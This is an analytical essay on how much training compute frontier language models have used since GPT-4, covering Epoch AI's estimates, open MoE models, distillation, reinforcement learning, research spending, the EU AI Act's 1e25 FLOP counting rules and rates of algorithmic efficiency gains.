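When neither is possible, Epoch AI estimates a model's training FLOP from its benchmark scores. It collects models whose training FLOP it knows and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve that relates score to FLOP. For a closed model, it uses each curve to find the FLOP that matches the model's score, then takes the median over all the benchmarks. Newer training methods get higher scores from the same compute, so Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

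This method infers compute by assuming an efficiency level, so nobody can use its estimates to find out whether efficiency changed. If a closed model's developer uses methods twice as efficient as those behind the reference models, the model will score as high as a reference model with twice the compute, and the estimate will be double the true figure. In a plot of scores against estimated compute, the closed model will then fall on the reference models' curve, hiding the efficiency gain. Epoch AI tells users to leave such estimates out of analyses of how benchmark scores relate to compute.

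Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the known compute of several models and estimating it from their scores. For DeepSeek-V2, an MoE model, the method estimated 4.6e24 FLOP against a true figure of 1.0e24. For Llama 3.1 405B it estimated 2.6e25, which was a third too low. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. An overestimate is the expected error for an efficient MoE model like DeepSeek-V2, and the estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also be too high if those models were more efficient than the reference models.

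Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, which use extra computation when they answer. It also declined to apply it to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, reasoning that techniques have improved since the reference models and the estimate would be too high. The list still includes these models, without estimates, because they match or outperform models above the threshold and come from companies with enough chips.

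The database also gives each entry a confidence label. According to Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a "confident" figure should be right within a factor of 3, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within 30. The documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, although the chip counts discussed earlier make a thirtyfold error very unlikely.

### The typical flagship

The list has figures for six models that leading developers offered as their best in 2024: the four in the table, plus Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both at 1.6e25. The median is 3.3e25, or 1.6 times GPT-4, and the highest is 1.8 times GPT-4. Four of the six figures are estimated from benchmark scores, with a typical error of 2.2-fold, so they are too uncertain to establish that the typical 2024 flagship took more compute than GPT-4.

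Amodei's remark that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train gives some independent support to the estimate of its compute. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, and the speed that Meta measured on its H100s, $20 million buys about 1.4e25 FLOP and $50 million buys 3.6e25. Sonnet therefore probably took between two-thirds and a little under twice as much compute as GPT-4.

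Training compute varied more among flagship models in 2025. Estimates for Anthropic's Sonnet models hardly changed, at 3.4e25 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.0e25 for Claude Sonnet 4. The larger Claude Opus 4 may have taken 1.5e26, but that figure is speculative, and Epoch AI gives a range of 5e25 to 2e26. xAI's two models took more than 20 times GPT-4's FLOP. The September 2025 statement that most state-of-the-art models had stayed below three times GPT-4's compute holds up fairly well for the Sonnet models. Epoch AI's analysts named Llama 4 Behemoth as a model above that threshold, but the list puts it below, at 5.2e25, or 2.5 times GPT-4. Epoch AI made that preliminary estimate while Meta was still training the model.

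The wider scale-up may have come at the end of that year. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, says Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably the first models since GPT-4 to be notably larger and also make full use of current techniques. It estimates that the large clusters of 2024 could provide 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, or about 2e26 to 5e26 FLOP. The comment infers this from the hardware, and neither Google nor Anthropic has confirmed it.

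In 2024 many more developers reached GPT-4's scale, and the number of large training runs grew quickly, but their size did not. Epoch AI's list has 33 models above 1e25 FLOP from twelve developers, and only four of the models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra) date from 2023. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 25 of the 33, and 22 of those estimates are less than three times the one for GPT-4. Another 22 models may be above the threshold, though Epoch AI thinks they are probably below it.

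### OpenAI's own models

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1e25 FLOP to train GPT-4, 2.2e25 for GPT-4 Turbo, 3.8e25 for GPT-4o, 6.4e25 for GPT-4.5, and less than that for GPT-5. Epoch derived every figure after GPT-4 from benchmark scores.

The estimate that GPT-4o took 3.8e25 FLOP to train is hard to reconcile with its price. Scaling down the leaked GPT-4 design to match GPT-4o's price and speed gave about 35 billion active parameters. A model of that size would have to train on 180 trillion tokens to use that much compute, about twelve times as many as DeepSeek-V3 did. With 100 billion active parameters it would still need 63 trillion. Either GPT-4o has many more active parameters than its price suggested or it took less compute than GPT-4. Nesov guesses that OpenAI trained GPT-4o with about 2e26 FLOP on the clusters of late 2023 and early 2024. This is even harder to reconcile with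 the price, because it would require at least 300 trillion tokens at 100 billion active parameters. His figure also seems high for the hardware, since 32,000 H100s running for three months at Meta's measured speed would do about 1e26 FLOP.

The benchmark-based estimate for GPT-4.5 is almost certainly too low. Chow and Gross-Whitaker, in the tmychow newsletter, take its pretraining compute to be ten times GPT-4's, or about 2e26. Lockwood, in *GPT-4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the compute "was not available as part of one cluster", so OpenAI had to split the run across several. Lockwood also notes that OpenAI charged 10 to 15 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's own analysts expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, which they estimated at around $500 million.

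A still higher estimate, in a comment on *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, puts GPT-4.5 at 100 to 200 times the compute of DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's models, or 3e26 to 6e26 FLOP. These estimates cover a tenfold range, and about 2e26 is a reasonable middle. With that figure, OpenAI's largest run grew tenfold in the two years after GPT-4, compared with about 70-fold in the little under three years from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

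Epoch AI's explanation of why GPT-5 then used less training compute begins with the balance between pretraining and post-training, which is everything a developer does to the model after pretraining. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more reinforcement learning in training reasoning models. After that, tripling the small amount of compute used for post-training helped at least as much as tripling the much larger amount used for pretraining.

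Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. A developer might spend $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could reach the same performance, which cuts the cost of the final run about ninefold. The analysts warn that they estimated the tenfold saving in pretraining from limited data and that the saving varies by benchmark.

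That explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new post-training to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training takes many experiments, which are slow and expensive on a large model because the model has to run in the training environments. It also takes high-quality data that OpenAI didn't yet have. OpenAI was short of time, since Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably one attempt at that model.

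All of this is inference from outside OpenAI. Nesov thinks, more simply, that GPT-5.1 and the reasoning model o3 were both built on GPT-4o's pretraining run. If GPT-5 was too, OpenAI did no new pretraining for it.

### Open MoE models

Developers of open models often publish active parameter and training token counts, so the formula gives training FLOP without a guess about efficiency. The table uses the counts given earlier.

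| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Ratio to GPT-4 | Grok 4 ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3e24 | 0.16 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0e24 | 0.14 | 170 |
| Ling-1T | 51 billion | 20 trillion | 6.1e24 | 0.29 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | over 32 trillion | over 9.4e24 | over 0.45 | under 53 |
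| MAI-Base-1 | 34.7 billion | 33.6 trillion | 7.0e24 | 0.33 | 70 |

All five took less than half of GPT-4's reported FLOP, unless DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on many more tokens than the 32 trillion it gives as a minimum. Grok 4 took 50 to 170 times as much compute as they did. The largest of the five took about a quarter as much as Llama 3.1 405B, so the most compute-intensive open model in this comparison is still a dense one from 2024. DeepSeek's training compute did grow nearly threefold in the 16 months from V3 to V4-Pro.

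Kimi K3 could be an exception because it has 104 billion active parameters. Moonshot AI has not published its token count, but training it on 34 trillion tokens, about as many as Microsoft used, would match GPT-4's FLOP. Matching Grok 4 would take 800 trillion tokens.

MAI-Base-1 offers a check on the formula. Lockwood calculates from Microsoft's report that the main phase, which processed 30 trillion tokens, took 3.76 million chip-hours on 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips at 20% utilisation. That comes to about 6.8e24 FLOP, compared with 6.2e24 by the formula. Lockwood estimates that this phase lasted 510 hours, or three weeks, including interruptions. At the same speed, those chips would have passed GPT-4's FLOP in about ten weeks, so Microsoft had the hardware for a GPT-4-scale run but chose a smaller one.

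### Why the largest runs stalled in 2024

Besides the high price of a cluster and the advantage of waiting for better methods, Erdil's article with Epoch AI gives several practical reasons for the lull. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't own their data centres, so they had to persuade cloud companies to build for them, and those companies might have wanted to see results from earlier models first. Building also takes time, and even xAI, which moved remarkably fast, needed four months to bring 100,000 H100s online. Each tenfold increase in scale also needs new engineering, and runs at leading laboratories often fail along the way.

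Since these obstacles affected most developers at the same time, Erdil considered their pause weak evidence that scaling had stopped working. He noted a similar lull after GPT-3.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports, based on press coverage, that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to serving users or final training runs. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would take 800,000 H100s for months, more than the 500,000 or so chips he thought OpenAI had at the start of 2025. A smaller run of 1e27 FLOP would have used about half of them for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said developers use so much computing for experiments because they want to be sure of the method before committing to a long and costly run.

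You also calculated that training a hundredfold larger model every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic. Training one every three years would require nearly fivefold annual growth, which he thought might be feasible. OpenAI's old pace of model generations was therefore bound to slow at some point, whatever the returns to scaling.

The chip shortage explains 2024 better than it explains GPT-5. By early 2025 OpenAI had already completed a larger training run for GPT-4.5, and it then released GPT-5, which took less compute. By that time, the shortage probably mattered less than the gains that post-training offered for less compute.

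### How the forecasts turned out

Early in 2025, Erdil expected the year's new models to use around 100,000 H100s and typically about 3e26 FLOP. These numbers are consistent, since 100,000 chips at Meta's measured speed do 3.1e26 FLOP in three months. xAI exceeded the forecast with both Grok 3 and Grok 4. GPT-4.5, at about 2e26, and Claude Opus 4, at perhaps 1.5e26, were within a factor of about two of it. But Erdil was forecasting the typical model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 all fell short, the two Sonnets by a factor of six or more. If the forum estimate for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 is right, the rest of the industry reached 3e26 at the very end of the year.

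He also expected prices to rise two- to threefold at first, because the new models would be larger. OpenAI raised its price at least tenfold for GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks lower serving costs may have been one reason OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model.

If Nesov's estimate for Mythos 5 is right, Josh You's forecast that no new pretraining run would reach 1e27 FLOP before 2027 was wrong by at least six months. Neither Anthropic nor Epoch AI has given a figure that could confirm or rule out the estimate.

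It is also unclear whether GPT-6 took more compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI had expected, because there is no reliable public estimate of the compute used for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Epoch AI based its forecast partly on an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. It calculated that within about a year, tripling post-training compute would cost nearly as much as tripling the whole training budget. Developers would then run out of cheap gains from post-training and have to spend more on the final run.

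In a third forecast, Epoch AI extrapolated that about 30 notable models would exceed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Its mid-2025 list had two, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, though the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. GPT-4.5 would be a third if the higher estimates of its training compute are right.

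## What computing does one model's pretraining FLOP leave out?

The pretraining figure for a model such as Kimi K2 or MAI-Base-1 counts only the run that trained that model on its pretraining text. The developer may also have used computing to train a larger model to teach it, generate some of the text with another model, continue training with reinforcement learning, and run many experiments beforehand. If this extra computing grew after GPT-4, the total computation behind each model could have risen greatly while pretraining FLOP stayed level.

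### Larger models as teachers

The best-documented teacher is Meta's unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 288 billion active parameters. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Behemoth taught Llama 4 Maverick, which has 17 billion active parameters and 400 billion in total. Meta trained Maverick to predict both the next token in the training text and the probability Behemoth gave to each alternative.

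Meta reported that its overall training mixture had more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth and Maverick each trained on 30 trillion, Behemoth would have taken 5.2e25 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's preliminary estimate, and Maverick 3.1e24. Maverick's pretraining FLOP would then leave out a run 17 times as large. Meta pretrained Behemoth on 32,000 chips at 390 trillion operations per second each, and at that speed 5.2e25 FLOP takes about 48 days.

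A teacher also has to process the student's text to supply probabilities for it. For Behemoth, processing 30 trillion tokens would take 2 × 288 billion × 30 trillion = 1.7e25 FLOP, more than five times the FLOP of Maverick's own pretraining. Meta avoided most of this computation by distilling during Behemoth's pretraining, so that the same forward passes served both models' training. It ran Behemoth separately only for text that it added to Maverick's training mixture.

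Other cases, such as the SemiAnalysis report about Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Erdil's guess about GPT-4o, remain unconfirmed. Developers can also learn from a competitor's model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Even at 10,000 tokens per exchange and a trillion active parameters, generating them would have taken only 2.6e23 FLOP, though they may have been very useful to MiniMax.

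### Text that another model wrote

A model's pretraining FLOP leaves out the computing used to generate any synthetic text it trains on. Each generated token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter of the generating model, even if the developer later discards it.

Suppose a student model with 50 billion active parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens, 5 trillion of which were generated by a teacher model with 300 billion active parameters. Pretraining the student takes 6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion = 6e24 FLOP. Generating the teacher's tokens takes 2 × 300 billion × 5 trillion = 3e24 FLOP. If the teacher also trained on 20 trillion tokens, its pretraining took 3.6e25 FLOP.

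| What the count includes | FLOP | Multiple of the student's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Student's pretraining only | 6e24 | 1 |
| Plus the teacher's writing, all of it used | 9e24 | 1.5 |
| Plus the teacher's writing, half of it discarded | 1.2e25 | 2 |
| Plus the teacher's writing, all of it used, and the teacher's own training | 4.5e25 | 7.5 |

Generating text takes more chip time per FLOP than training does. At DeepSeek's utilisation of about 7% for generating text and 17% for training, the 3e24 FLOP used to generate text would occupy the chips for longer than the student's entire pretraining run.

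Even so, 1.5 times is a modest addition, well inside the uncertainty of most compute estimates for closed models. For the uncounted computing to match GPT-4.5's run, at about 2e26 FLOP, the teacher would have to generate some 330 trillion tokens and the developer would have to keep only one in 67.

The 7.5-fold figure is larger but is a poor measure of growth at the frontier. A teacher's run can serve several students, so adding all of it to each student's total counts the same computation repeatedly. If four students shared this teacher equally, each student's total would be 1.8e25 FLOP, three times its own pretraining. The teacher's run, at 3.6e25 FLOP, was also ordinary for 2024, only 1.7 times GPT-4's. Distillation can explain why a small model performs like a much larger one, but it hides a scale-up only if the teacher's run was far larger than the known runs. Behemoth, the only teacher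 whose size is public, used about a ninth of Grok 3's FLOP.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Reinforcement learning also requires a model to generate large amounts of text. In GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, the model generates several answers to each question, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes another 6, so by the formula training accounts for three-quarters of the arithmetic. Generation can still take up most of the chips' time because it uses them so inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning.

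In early 2025 this stage was still small for most models. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* gives a typical range of 1e23 to 1e24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* notes that developers have published little about it, so outsiders have calculated most of the available ratios:

| Model | Reasoning training | Pretraining of the base model | Ratio |
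|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6e23 FLOP | 3.3e24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 18% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 1e23 FLOP | 3.8e25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.3% |
| OpenAI's o1 and o3 family | not disclosed | 1e25 to 5e25 (GPT-4o) | 1% to 30%, assumed by Epoch AI |

These ratios don't all measure the same thing. Some developers include supervised training on worked answers in their reasoning stage. Nvidia relied heavily on text from other models, and its 1e23 FLOP excludes the computing used to generate that text. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which also used a lot of synthetic text, took less than 1e20 FLOP in its reasoning stage.

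OpenAI has said that it used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, which it had released four months earlier. Epoch AI interprets this as referring only to reasoning training. If o3's reinforcement learning used 30% as much compute as its base model's pretraining, which is one end of the assumed range, another tenfold increase would bring it to three times the pretraining compute.

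Leaving out post-training compute could matter most for OpenAI's models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base, and that for 18 months OpenAI's gains came from post-training alone. If so, these models share one pretraining figure, which leaves out all the growth in training compute between them, although GPT-5's total was probably still below GPT-4.5's.

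*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) reported that, as of June 2025, laboratories still generally spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. Later that year, the publication *Transformer* reported that the cost of post-training was becoming comparable to that of pretraining. No developer of a leading 2026 model appears to have published a ratio of the two costs.

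One substitute is a scaling law that covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits one and uses it to estimate the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between the two stages. The best share for reinforcement learning rises with total compute, while the best amount of pretraining text stays close to the Chinchilla recommendation. A lower pretraining loss predicts a higher score for the same reinforcement-learning compute, and more pretraining text makes the score rise faster as that compute grows. This suggests that developers with more compute should use more of it on both stages, but it is an extrapolation from fitted curves and doesn't show what any laboratory did.

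### Experiments and runs nobody saw

The computing that produced no released model is by far the largest omission. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, plus $1.8 billion on serving users. The final runs behind the models it released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 cost about $500 million, or about 10% of the $5 billion. The rest went to small-scale tests, basic research, synthetic data, "derisking" runs that prepare for a large run, and any large model that OpenAI trained and kept private.

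GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the $500 million. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million and, at the speed Meta measured on its own H100s, 2.7e26 FLOP.

The $5 billion total depends on how many years the research compute spending covers. Press reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. With three years, the total would be $6 billion, and final runs would make up about 8% of it. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter.

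Two Chinese companies that went public in January 2026, MiniMax and Z.ai, also spent most of their research computing budgets on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu compared the spending in the companies' prospectuses with estimates for their released models, and found that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Leaving out MiniMax's video models lowers its share to 12.2%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on video. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

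Developers ran experiments before GPT-4 too, so a large share of computing for experiments is a hidden scale-up only if that share grew faster than the final runs did. OpenAI reportedly spent over $400 million on compute and data in 2022, and the leaked cost of GPT-4's run is $63 million, or about 16% of that. On these rough figures, spending on everything except final runs rose 13-fold in two years, from about $340 million to $4.5 billion. Spending on final runs rose about eightfold, mostly because of GPT-4.5. Measured in dollars, OpenAI's research computing therefore grew greatly while its main product, GPT-4o, stayed near GPT-4's scale.

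A single secret run of 1e27 FLOP is unlikely, though the budget could have covered it. Such a run would take about 690 million H100-hours, or $1.4 billion at $2 per hour, but it would have lasted more than nine months on 100,000 chips, the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5's cluster. The accounts can't rule out an unreleased model closer to GPT-4.5's size. Spending has since grown further. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion for all computing, roughly triple the 2025 budget.

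### Where the European Commission draws the line

Regulators have had to decide which of this computing to count toward a model's total. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is as capable as the most advanced ones if its cumulative training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks and meet extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting incidents. The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this category.

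The Commission published its counting method in July 2025, in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions:

| Computing | Does it count towards 1e25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the weights | Yes |
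| Writing synthetic text that isn't public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training earlier weights that the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Writing synthetic text that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model used for distillation | No |
| Training reward models, which score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments in generating data | No |
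| Evaluations and safety testing | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. The European Commission (2025) allows compute estimates to be off by 30% either way and counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations the same.

Under these rules, the student in the example comes to 9e24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Rejecting slightly more than a quarter of the teacher's output would push the total over it, as would reinforcement learning on the scale of DeepSeek-R1's (18% of pretraining). Publishing the synthetic text would lower the count to 6e24 FLOP without changing the model. The teacher's 3.6e25 FLOP never counts, although it is by far the largest item.

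Leaving out the teacher avoids counting one run many times, but two models with the same count can then differ greatly in how much computing was used to produce them. Maverick's own pretraining took about 3e24 FLOP. If Meta had run the teacher, Behemoth, separately over all of Maverick's training text, the extra 1.7e25 FLOP might have counted as synthetic data and put Maverick well over the threshold. Because Meta trained the two together, most of that computing was part of training Behemoth.

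The Commission also offers a shortcut, 6 × total parameters × tokens, for dense models only. For DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model, this formula gives 6e25 FLOP, six times the threshold, but the run used about a third of the threshold. An MoE developer has to count operations from the architecture or from chip use.

These guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it will base its enforcement on them. Its powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass 1e25 FLOP. Experts and EU governments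 had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to this.

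## Did gains in efficiency hide a scale-up?

Growth could also escape notice inside the pretraining run itself. A FLOP count treats every operation alike, but developers have kept finding ways to get a better model out of the same number of operations. Researchers combine the amount of computation and its yield in one quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = training FLOP × efficiency gain over a reference recipe

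A recipe is the model's design, training settings and data, which together determine how good a model a given number of FLOP produces. If a new recipe reaches the old one's quality with a third of the FLOP, the efficiency gain is 3, and a run of 1e25 FLOP with the new recipe has an effective compute of 3e25 FLOP relative to the old one. A run's effective compute therefore depends on which recipe is used as the reference.

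People who say that efficiency hid a scale-up may mean that training FLOP grew while falling parameter counts made models look smaller. This happened to a modest extent with Llama 3.1 405B. They may instead mean that FLOP stayed flat while effective compute grew. In that case, efficiency replaced a scale-up instead of hiding one, because developers got better models from runs of the same size.

### Counting from GPT-4, not from a dense model

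Multiplying a recent MoE model's FLOP by its efficiency leverage over a dense model overstates growth since GPT-4, because GPT-4 was reportedly an MoE model too and already had part of that efficiency gain. Developers have since gained only what comes from making their models sparser than GPT-4 and their experts smaller.

The difference is large enough to reverse the conclusion for DeepSeek-V3. By the usual formula, GPT-4 took 2.2e25 FLOP, 6.6 times as much as V3's 3.3e24. The two runs had equal effective compute only if V3's recipe was 6.6 times as efficient as GPT-4's.

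The scaling law that Tian and colleagues fitted gives a rough idea of how much of this could come from sparsity. It depends on the share of experts active on each token and on granularity, which is higher for smaller experts. V3 uses nine of its 257 experts, counting the shared one, and has a granularity of 7. GPT-4 reportedly used two of 16. In the leak, each expert has about twice as many weights as attention does, which is the usual ratio in a transformer with full-sized feed-forward layers and implies a granularity of 0.5. Tian and colleagues tested nothing below 2, so the table gives both values for GPT-4:

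| Design | Experts active | Granularity | Leverage over a dense model at 1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as leaked | 12.5% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 with the largest experts tested | 12.5% | 2 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.5% | 7 | 12 |

On these figures, V3's design needs 2.8 to 4.5 times less FLOP than GPT-4's for the same loss, well short of the 6.6-fold difference in their raw FLOP. If nothing else about the recipe had changed, V3 would have had 40% to 70% of GPT-4's effective compute. Converted to dense equivalents, V3's run comes to 4e25 FLOP, using the full factor of 12, and GPT-4's to between 6e25 and 9e25. V3 looks like a scale-up only when its dense equivalent is compared with GPT-4's raw 2.2e25.

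These numbers extrapolate the law to about 10,000 times the compute of the largest runs it was based on. The figure of 12 is at least plausible because it is close to V3's 11.5-fold saving over Llama 3.1 405B, though sparsity was not the only source of that saving. Other estimates are lower. The law of Ludziejewski and colleagues gives a 32-expert model a total saving of 4.5-fold over a dense one at this scale, so the part gained since GPT-4 must be smaller. A comment on *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* estimates that extra sparsity gave V3's successor R1 and Kimi K2 about twice the effective compute per FLOP of a model with one-eighth of its parameters active. Overtraining may have cancelled some of this gain, according to the comment.

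Sparsity can't explain why Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model, outscored the original GPT-4. If Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, as it did Llama 3 70B, the run took 6.3e24 FLOP, and GPT-4's took 3.5 times as much. GPT-4's design was also 2.7 to 4.2 times more efficient than a dense one. To match GPT-4, Meta had to be 9 to 15 times more efficient in other ways, such as through better data and post-training. Those gains were probably larger than any that developers got from making models sparser than GPT-4.

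### How fast do recipes improve?

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, along with each model's size, amount of training text and date. Then they fitted a scaling law in which a year of progress has the same effect as a larger model and more text:

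effective size = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀))

effective text = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, *Y* the year of publication and *Y₀* a reference year. Training FLOP is proportional to *N* × *D*, so better training recipes raise effective compute at the rate *a* + *b*. The fit implies that the FLOP needed for a given quality halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or falls about threefold a year. This estimate covers only pretraining, and the method cannot separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms.

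Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, brought the estimate up to date. Models now reach the top score on most benchmarks within a year or two, so the team put 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

capability = k · ln(training FLOP) + b

where *k* is the return to compute and *b* the quality of the recipe. To estimate *k*, they used three generations of Llama models, assuming that Meta used one recipe within each generation, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the two gives the efficiency gain, e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year.

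The result depends heavily on the slope *k*. Llama 2's slope of 0.20 gives a factor of 4 a year, while Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12 gives a factor of 20, because a weaker return to compute means more of the improvement is attributed to the recipe. With the statistical uncertainty, the range is a factor of 1 to 50 a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports the fastest of these rates. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with the least training compute at the time. The compute required fell 16- to 60-fold a year. This rate measures catch-up, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability. A developer who is catching up can train on the outputs of a larger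 model without counting that model's FLOP.

Distillation of this kind makes effective compute a misleading measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. This looks like a thirtyfold efficiency gain, even though a developer whose largest run is 1e25 FLOP can't use distillation to match the quality of a 3e26 run until a teacher of that quality exists. For this reason Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation.

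A trend line fitted to a few models can also reflect differences between companies rather than progress over time. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times. The same article makes a more believable comparison between OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3, which took about the same compute to train but scored far lower on the MMLU knowledge test. This comparison implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Epoch AI's best guess for all training, including post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50.

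Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, get a lower rate of about 2.1 times a year from small experiments that they extrapolated to larger scales. GPT-4 and V3 came out 21 months apart, so each rate implies a different effective compute for V3:

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | V3's effective compute ÷ GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
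| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10 | 8.5 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 | 19 to 200 |

A rough check narrows this range. On the 2025 capability scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.97. V3 isn't among the published examples, but it performed somewhere between GPT-4o and Sonnet in DeepSeek's own tests. With the average *k* of 0.168, that would give V3 about 3 to 9 times GPT-4's effective compute, so its recipe would be 18 to 60 times as efficient, a gain of 5 to 10 times per year. Sparser and finer experts would account for a factor of 2.8 to 4.5, leaving a factor of 4 to 21 for everything else. This check uses the same scale and slope as the sixfold estimate, so it doesn't independently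 support that figure.

In V3, efficiency therefore replaced scale. DeepSeek built a better model than GPT-4 with less than a sixth of the FLOP, mostly for reasons unrelated to V3's total parameter count.

### Better data, and gains that need scale

Three published figures for efficiency gains are about 3 or 4 times a year, including the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues and a guess by Amodei. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the figures agree by coincidence. Two are about training, and the third is about the cost of running models, which has fallen mainly because of distillation.

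Much of the gain in training seems to come from data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, September 2026) experimentally compared improvements in model design and training methods, from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, with improvements in text collections over roughly the same years. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on the whole web and uses a classifier to pick text that should improve the model. Data accounted for most of the progress, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

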